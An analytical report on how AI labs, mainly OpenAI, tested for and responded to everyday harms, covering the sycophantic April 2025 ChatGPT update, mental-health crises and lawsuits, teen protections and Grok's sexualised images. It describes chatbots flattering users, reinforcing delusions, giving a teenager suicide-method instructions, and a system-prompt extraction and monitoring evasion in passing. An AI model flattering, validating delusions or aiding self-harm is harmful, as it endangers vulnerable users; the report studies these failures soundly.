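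Outside testing is a better sign of the difference. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on alignment tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and another on the institute's tests of how easily people can monitor the model. None of its sections on model safety or health is devoted to an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6.2 also put much more weight on catastrophic risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, lists the card's seven highlights, which include stronger hacking skills, the first public release of a model rated High for self-improvement, and a greater ability to evade monitoring. None is about users in distress. The GPT-6 Astra summary two months earlier had mentioned both high-severity situations and users under 18. The difference probably reflects what had changed in the new model more than what OpenAI tested, since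 companies write such summaries to announce news.

It is hard to track progress over several years with these scores. OpenAI introduced harder tests for everyday harms after its models did so well on the older ones that the scores stopped being informative. It also changes its policies, test cases and graders between system cards, and advises against directly comparing scores from different cards. A reader can learn that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but can't easily work out how much safer ChatGPT has become for a suicidal user since 2024.

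Chalkidis and Søgaard were right that company documents up to 2025 contained little about mental health, but this is no longer true of OpenAI's. Its system cards now cover emotional reliance, which is close to what Chalkidis and Søgaard mean by addiction. Coverage of deskilling hasn't grown in the same way, and there is still a shortage of conference papers on all these subjects.

The findings on bias and the environment are less out of date. OpenAI has added tests mainly on mental health and teenagers, which were not among the seven subjects Reuel and colleagues scored. A lab could therefore do far more for users in crisis than it did in 2025 and still get almost the same score.

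OpenAI's published tests for weapons risks and for mental health both grew during the same year. This is evidence against a simple version of crowding out, in which each new weapons test replaces a test for harms to users. It doesn't show whether other work displaced bias testing, or which work did. People who used to test for bias could have shifted their attention to mental health, in which case two kinds of everyday-harm work would be competing.

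### Google, Anthropic and the outside testers

OpenAI's record can't stand in for that of other labs. Reuel and colleagues scored them all by the same method, for models released up to the autumn of 2025:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
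| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Anthropic's low overall score is due in large part to subjects other than harm to users. It scored zero on environmental costs and on the working conditions of data workers, but about as well as OpenAI on sensitive content. Meta's high score depends heavily on its environmental reporting. All four scores are averages over several years, so they may hide the declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic.

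A long system card doesn't guarantee a high score on this scale. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called an earlier OpenAI card a light read and thought it lacked many things found in Anthropic's. That is one commentator's opinion, and someone who cares mostly about dangerous capabilities and alignment will notice different gaps from someone who studies bias. Both could be right, because Anthropic may explain its alignment tests at length but give less detail about how its models treat different groups of people.

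In August 2026 Transluce, an outside evaluator, published a mental health comparison of 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and assessed 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled when a user wrote fiction or played a role involving suicide.

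OpenAI and Anthropic helped with this work by sharing anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, which made the simulated users more realistic. They and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the interfaces that programmers use (APIs). This matters because most outside evaluators test through APIs, while most people in a crisis use the apps. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model reached through an API may lack many of the protections that the developer builds into its own app. Even a third-party study that gets full marks for detail may therefore describe a product that few distressed people use.

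## Why did OpenAI release a sycophantic ChatGPT in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had tested the update for many things before releasing it, but not for sycophancy. The decision to release it is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations and the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted.

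### How version HH won

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, a live comparison that gives different versions to different groups of users. One candidate, known internally as HH, performed best. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

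HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model to get a sense of how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Some of the team's members had already told The Verge in February that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*.

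Accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. In that case, the people who approved the release may have overruled vague unease rather than a specific warning.

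OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It went with the test results and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. Other answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a user for speaking their truth after they reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

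People liked HH in the A/B test and hated it a few days later. This may be because people in the test saw one friendly answer at a time, whereas after the release they could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was praising everybody. The people who complained may also have been unusual. The New York Times describes them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and many others may have kept enjoying the praise.

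### How a reward for approval produces flattery

When OpenAI refines a model, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and decides how much weight to give each signal. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell homemade candles. An honest answer points out that they have no savings and suggests starting at weekends. A flattering answer calls the plan brave and tells them to trust their instincts. Say the main reward signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users' thumbs give them 4 and 9. (All these numbers are invented.) The total then depends on how much weight the thumbs get:

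| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 | Honest |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 | Flattering |

In this example, the flattering answer scores higher once thumbs ratings make up more than 37.5% of the score. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot. Over many such conversations, the model learns to flatter in general, including when someone asks about their medication.

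This matches OpenAI's diagnosis that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down immediately, long before they know whether the candle business will fail. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model passed its A/B test, but the test measured much the same kind of approval the model had been trained to win, so it was badly suited to catching the problem.

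Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably weren't the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and given it fresher data. The company suspects that several changes that looked good individually caused the problem in combination. The system prompt may have contributed too. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker who claimed to have extracted it found an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI hasn't published how much each change contributed.

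OpenAI had relied on user approval since GPT-4o's original training, well before April, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on these preferences were hardly any better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

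### Why the restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman had already posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. When GG was released, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that voters on LM Arena had ranked it second.

According to the New York Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back further than GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process to measure what it was giving up for those gains. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*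 date its final removal from ChatGPT to February 2026.

### Why no test stopped the release

OpenAI's second explanation lists the checks that a new version went through at the time:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Vibe checks | Experienced staff's impressions of the model | "Slightly off" |
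| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some tests on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to launch |
| Frontier-risk tests | Severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for potentially frontier models only | None published |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and usage patterns | Users liked it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly focused on misuse by malicious users, and a flattering chatbot can harm people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress. It was studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but hadn't made this research part of its release process.

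OpenAI could have known to look for sycophancy. A researcher identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone could download. OpenAI had also written in its own Model Spec that the model should not flatter users or agree with them all the time. The New York Times reports that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test but realised only after the April release how urgently it needed one.

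A sycophancy test developed elsewhere might still have missed the problem. Many such tests check whether a model changes its answer to suit a user's stated opinion, which isn't the same as praising a terrible business plan. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, criticised the company in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* for not running the right tests, but also wondered what those tests would have shown.

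### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this even if the evidence came from staff impressions, and even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. According to the Wall Street Journal, it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

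If OpenAI keeps its promise about staff impressions, it won't repeat the April decision. But the company didn't say who would decide whether an impression was serious enough, and it didn't give the Model Behavior team a veto. In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

OpenAI has since shown some signs of improvement. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI responded quickly, but only after the update had launched. In August OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

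### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four employees who described it to the New York Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, one of which was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had declared a code orange over sycophancy that spring and put more resources into the problem, according to the Wall Street Journal.

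Two months later Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals" to get OpenAI's models to the top of LM Arena. The Journal reports that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on those signals and could now benefit from them. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

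A target for daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI was willing to make ChatGPT sycophantic again. People also return to a product because it is useful, and the company gives this as its reason for tracking how often they return. It could try to reach the target with faster answers or better search. But Turley's complaint was about a model that OpenAI had deliberately made less flattering, so the company was again under pressure to give people more of what they liked. The memo came six months after the April release, so it is evidence that this pressure continued, but it doesn't show what the people who approved HH were thinking.

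### Weapons tests, engagement or measurement?

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI took weapons risks more seriously than sycophancy. Weapons tests could block a launch, but the company let good scores outweigh the Model Behavior team's doubts. OpenAI admitted that its reviews of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than those of the severe risks it tracked. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica found it strange that the company still considered such behaviour less pressing than cyberattacks or biological weapons.

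But weapons tests can have a higher status without using up the resources for a sycophancy test. OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ten days before the release, dropping persuasion from the risks it covered. The revised framework applied to incremental updates only if their capabilities had increased unexpectedly. HH was a modified version of a year-old model, so it probably didn't need new weapons tests. A basic sycophancy test would also have been cheap, since the questions were free and software could run them.

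Georgetown Law notes that safety researchers left OpenAI in the year before the update, including nearly half of those working on artificial general intelligence. Most of them probably focused on catastrophic risks. If their departure made the April failure more likely, OpenAI was neglecting both kinds of work, which would be better explained by commercial pressure than by catastrophic-risk work crowding out work on everyday harms. Weapons testing may even have helped OpenAI fix the problem, because the company promised to let behaviour problems block a launch "like we do other safety risks".

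Years of building tests for weapons risks may have left OpenAI with too few engineers to finish the sycophancy test sooner, but neither the company nor the employees who spoke to the New York Times have said what the people who could have built the sycophancy test were working on instead.

There is much stronger evidence that user metrics outranked the staff's judgment, because OpenAI says so itself. The company launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", despite its experts' doubts. OpenAI doesn't say that daily return rates decided this, and a manager who saw that people preferred HH could sincerely have thought it was better for them. But employees' accounts make it likely that return rates influenced the decision. By April, return rates had become an important measure of success for Turley's product team, which had begun tracking usage closely in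 early 2023 over some colleagues' objections. Nobody has publicly identified who approved the release, so how they weighed return rates against users' preference for HH is hard to know.

OpenAI favored the metrics partly because sycophancy was hard to measure. The A/B test produced figures that managers could compare, while the Model Behavior team had only an impression, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people will put more effort into the measurable goal. Jessica adds that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of specific dangerous information, and that people's ideas of an appropriate personality may shift. These difficulties are a good excuse for not knowing what months of flattery would do to a vulnerable person, but a poor one for having no sycophancy test three years after Anthropic had built one.

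## How have labs responded to users in mental-health crises?

OpenAI's employees were arguing about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. The company sold access to its language model to developers, including Replika, whose app let people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with these companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

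The New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted describes the debate that followed in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for "adult content". The ban covered the erotic messages but not emotional dependence, which can develop without them. Krueger later said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

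OpenAI first studied its own users' emotional wellbeing in 2024, after it gave ChatGPT a more human voice. Outside testers had told the voice "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used it daily. To the researchers' surprise, the voice made no difference. People who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

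Participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness could have caused heavy use or heavy use could have caused loneliness. Either way, heavy use would help a lab find users at risk. But OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. One of the company's first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and nine of those people went to hospital and three died.

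### The Raine case and the later lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. According to the New York Times, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and offered instructions for a method in its final messages. He died in April. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations but did not accept that this had caused his death.

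OpenAI argued in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the court also needed to know about Raine's mental health and circumstances. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December, Raine's family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The two sides seem to disagree less about what ChatGPT wrote than about its context and effects.

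By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that in 2026 a mother alleged the chatbot's design had led to her daughter's suicide. Florida sued OpenAI that June. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Four individuals' cases were filed the same day, including one over the death of a 15-year-old brought by Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing the plaintiffs. Many of the group's dozen earlier cases are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California, and the group expects the new ones to join them. All these claims about harm from ChatGPT are still allegations.

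The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. That accusation may be easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim, because a state suing over misleading statements may not have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death.

The states' complaints cover more than everyday harm. Bernard and Hendrix describe them as citing suicides, delusions and sycophancy, but also the Hugging Face break-in and the unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These suits seem unlikely to make OpenAI neglect catastrophic risks, since they give its lawyers a reason to ask for more work on both those risks and everyday harm.

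### What the prevalence estimates can show

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, made by Johannes Heidecke's safety team, included about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. After GPT-5's release in August, the team analysed a statistical sample of conversations for signs in what people wrote, so the figures aren't counts of people with a diagnosis.

Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose that 700 out of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. A program that detects 90% of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the estimate is more than twice the true number. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the estimate would be about 730. (These error rates are invented.) Clinicians can correct for such errors by checking a sample of the flagged conversations,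 but they may disagree about ambiguous ones.

The estimates could also be too low, since some people hide their distress. Mental-health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5–15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's, since people prone to delusions may not show signs of them in a particular week. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats Wired's estimate that 2.4 million people were possibly expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot ahead of their real lives. That appears to be the sum of two groups of 1.2 million, which would count anyone in both twice.

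These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and it may help them. The sample was also taken after GPT-5's release, so it can't show how many users were in crisis that spring, when GPT-4o was most flattering.

### GPT-5 and the October 2025 update

GPT-5 was less quick to validate users than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. When it launched, though, OpenAI was still working on better ways to measure how models respond to distress, as the company recalled in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). On 3 October it updated the model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies in automated tests before and after the update:

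| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The 27% suggests that OpenAI released GPT-5 with serious weaknesses that it could fix within two months. But if the test cases were especially difficult, as they were in OpenAI's later tests, the figure doesn't mean that most people with psychosis got a bad answer in August.

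OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%. The table implies reductions of about 89%, 61% and 94%, so the 65–80% figure must come from another measurement. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39–52% fewer undesired answers, a smaller improvement even though GPT-4o was the more sycophantic model. The clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders or judged different conversations.

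Outside researchers also found improvements. Psychiatrists at Stanford tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised the model for giving advice suited to a person's symptoms instead of a generic suggestion to call a crisis line, but said it missed harmful patterns in long conversations. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

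OpenAI's new release tests for emotional reliance and mental health measured how often the model's answers did not break the company's rules, a score OpenAI called "not_unsafe". This is a reasonable minimum for a release, but a model could score well by giving bland, unhelpful answers.

In mid-October, after users complained that GPT-5 was cold but before OpenAI published its test results, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. OpenAI let customers choose ChatGPT's personality and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing the policy it had adopted after the Replika debate. It announced this plan before getting advice from a new council of outside experts, which it said it would ask how erotica might affect users' wellbeing.

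### Safety summaries

Long conversations were a weakness in both the Raine case and the Stanford tests, and the problem gets worse when someone starts a new chat. A person might describe wanting to die on Monday, then ask an innocent-looking question about medicines in a new chat on Wednesday. A model with access only to the second chat would have no evidence of the risk.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which it describes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for the task. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT might then refuse to give certain details, try to calm the situation or suggest safer alternatives. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI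 on when to create the notes and how long they should remain relevant.

OpenAI also trained the model to consider warning signs from earlier in the same long conversation. The rate of safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases, but by only 16% when the user might harm someone else. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how good the model became, because a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

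In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger. In everyday chats, though, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

### MentalHealthBench

Most tests of how chatbots handle mental health focus on emergencies. OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026 to cover a wider range of concerns, including everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone else. The Chinese news site DoNews reports in *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, divided into non-acute, high-risk and emergency situations. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers.

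Clinicians from 22 countries helped write its 5,262 scoring criteria, about four for each conversation. The criteria have different weights, so a serious omission can lower a model's score more than a clumsy phrase. Criteria written for a particular conversation can also give credit for useful advice, which the "not_unsafe" score doesn't measure. Synthetic conversations protect people's privacy, but real users may ramble, contradict themselves or change the subject in ways that simulated users don't.

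Because the test is public, outsiders can examine it and rival labs can use it. OpenAI's earlier HealthBench, which tests medical conversations in general, already appears in reports by Anthropic and Meta, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). *HealthBench-Psych* compared 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations most relevant to mental health. The leading models were statistically tied, which may mean that they are about equally good or that the questions are too easy or too few to separate them.

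### The verdict on ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or appear to belong, to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to pause marketing it. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But ChatGPT gave no crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided beforehand that it should.

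The testers also checked the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. They set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents' accounts, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent's account received an alert. In separate tests lasting several weeks, the parents' accounts received four alerts. Two of these came before the launch, one arriving three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after.

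Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious a single one is. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. This is a weakness in the experiment, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. The delay is also a problem because a parent who links an account out of worry may need the alert that evening.

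Other results are less certain. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not account for every difference. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its testers agreed. These problems make its before-and-after comparison less reliable, but they don't account for an hour of explicit messages that triggered no alert.

Common Sense Media's ratings of ChatGPT have got worse while most tests have found the models getting better. The organization called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" in 2025, according to the radio station KPUG, then a high risk that October. Part of the explanation may be that the 2026 assessment also covered parental alerts and the software that guesses a user's age, which a better model doesn't fix. That software never moved the testers' adult-registered accounts into the teen version, even when the testers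 said they were 13.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI detected the danger in Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations and suspended the account in June 2025. It didn't tell the police because it judged that the conversations did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Decoder reported that a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, in which Van Rootselaar was the suspect, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. OpenAI contacted the police only after learning of the attack.

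A company that reports users only when danger is imminent will miss someone who waits eight months to act. Suspending the account can make this worse, because the company can no longer see what the person writes. A lower threshold would probably have led OpenAI to report this case, but also to report many people who write violent fantasies and never hurt anyone.

### How the labs compare

In Transluce's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of conversations. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, years before Opus 4, so having a test evidently wasn't enough to prevent the problem. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, and almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. The older models' rates may overstate how often they did this in public use,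 because Transluce could test them only through APIs, without the original apps' safeguards. But for newer models, it found that the apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

Other comparisons give no clear winner. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of the six models tested, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous signs of it. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all failed to reliably recognise mental-health conditions that affect teenagers.

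Two tests from autumn 2026 seem to give conflicting results for current models. *K-Bench* (2026) found that they could perform remarkably well in conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug use. But in about 35% of conversations in Scale AI's DistressBench, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified the distress and still gave no referral to a crisis service, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). TIME reported the same pattern in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026).

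Both results could be right, because a sympathetic and sensible answer can still omit a crisis-line number. Clinicians also differ on what they want from a chatbot. Vasan praised GPT-5 for going beyond the generic advice to call a crisis line, whereas DistressBench counts a missing referral as a failure. A chatbot should probably give the number whenever someone may be in immediate danger and then keep talking, but a model trained to do one may fail to do the other.

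The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in 2024, about a year before the Raine family sued OpenAI. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. Character.AI has a harder problem than the makers of general assistants because it sells companionship, and reducing emotional reliance weakens the reason people use its product. OpenAI can make ChatGPT less of a friend and still sell a useful tool for writing and programming.

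### What prompted the changes?

| OpenAI's change | What may have prompted it |
|---|---|
| Ban on adult content (2021) | Employees' worries about Replika |
| Less validating default model (August 2025) | The April update, the MIT research, and users' emails and complaints |
| Parental controls (September 2025) | The Raine lawsuit and press coverage |
| Better responses to distress and new release tests (October 2025) | Work that began before the lawsuit, probably speeded up by it |
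| Safety summaries (May 2026) | Known failures in long conversations |
| ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Lawsuits, bad ratings and public concern about children |

Lawsuits probably had their clearest effect on protections for teenagers. On 2 September 2025, shortly after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers and easier access to emergency services, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap*. But some of this work began before the lawsuit. Heidecke had given a presentation on protecting vulnerable users in June, and when OpenAI launched GPT-5, a few weeks before the suit, it said it was developing better tests. States were also starting to regulate companion chatbots, so the effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from that of regulation.

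Research seems to have influenced what OpenAI changed more than when it acted. Krueger's tests in 2020 and the MIT trial in 2024 both pointed to risks that the company addressed on a large scale only after reports of people being harmed. The New York Times attributes the earlier disagreements to competing views about adults' freedom and to the company's interest in how often users returned. It doesn't describe weapons testing as an obstacle.

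A shortage of willing researchers doesn't explain the delay either. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside studies of AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). Split equally, that would have been less than $2,000 per application.

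## Why did safety frameworks not prevent AI-made sexual harassment?

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised pictures of real people. Most of the people pictured had probably not agreed to this, and many may never have used Grok. xAI had a frontier safety framework at the time and published an update to it the day after the image feature launched.

### What Grok produced

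Grok operates inside X (formerly Twitter), where it posts its replies publicly. According to The Independent, X launched a feature on 29 December 2025 for altering photographs of real people. Users could have Grok undress the person in a photograph, put them in a bikini or pose them sexually.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had produced and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised.

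The group also estimated that 23,338 images showed children, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. That corresponds to about 101 images in the sample. With so few, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and some of the age estimates may also be wrong.

The 3 million figure has a different weakness. CCDH's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and the researchers didn't examine the original photographs, the users' requests or whether anyone had consented. Some users were probably altering pictures of themselves. But even if nine in ten of the images were harmless, about 300,000 would remain. Computer Weekly reported a separate study by the research group AI Forensics, which used 50,000 posts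 mentioning Grok from around the launch. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

### Limits, investigations and lawsuits

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after launch, and on 14 January added technical limits on undressing people. According to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, X said the new limits applied to all users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X was also slow to remove existing images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

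In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

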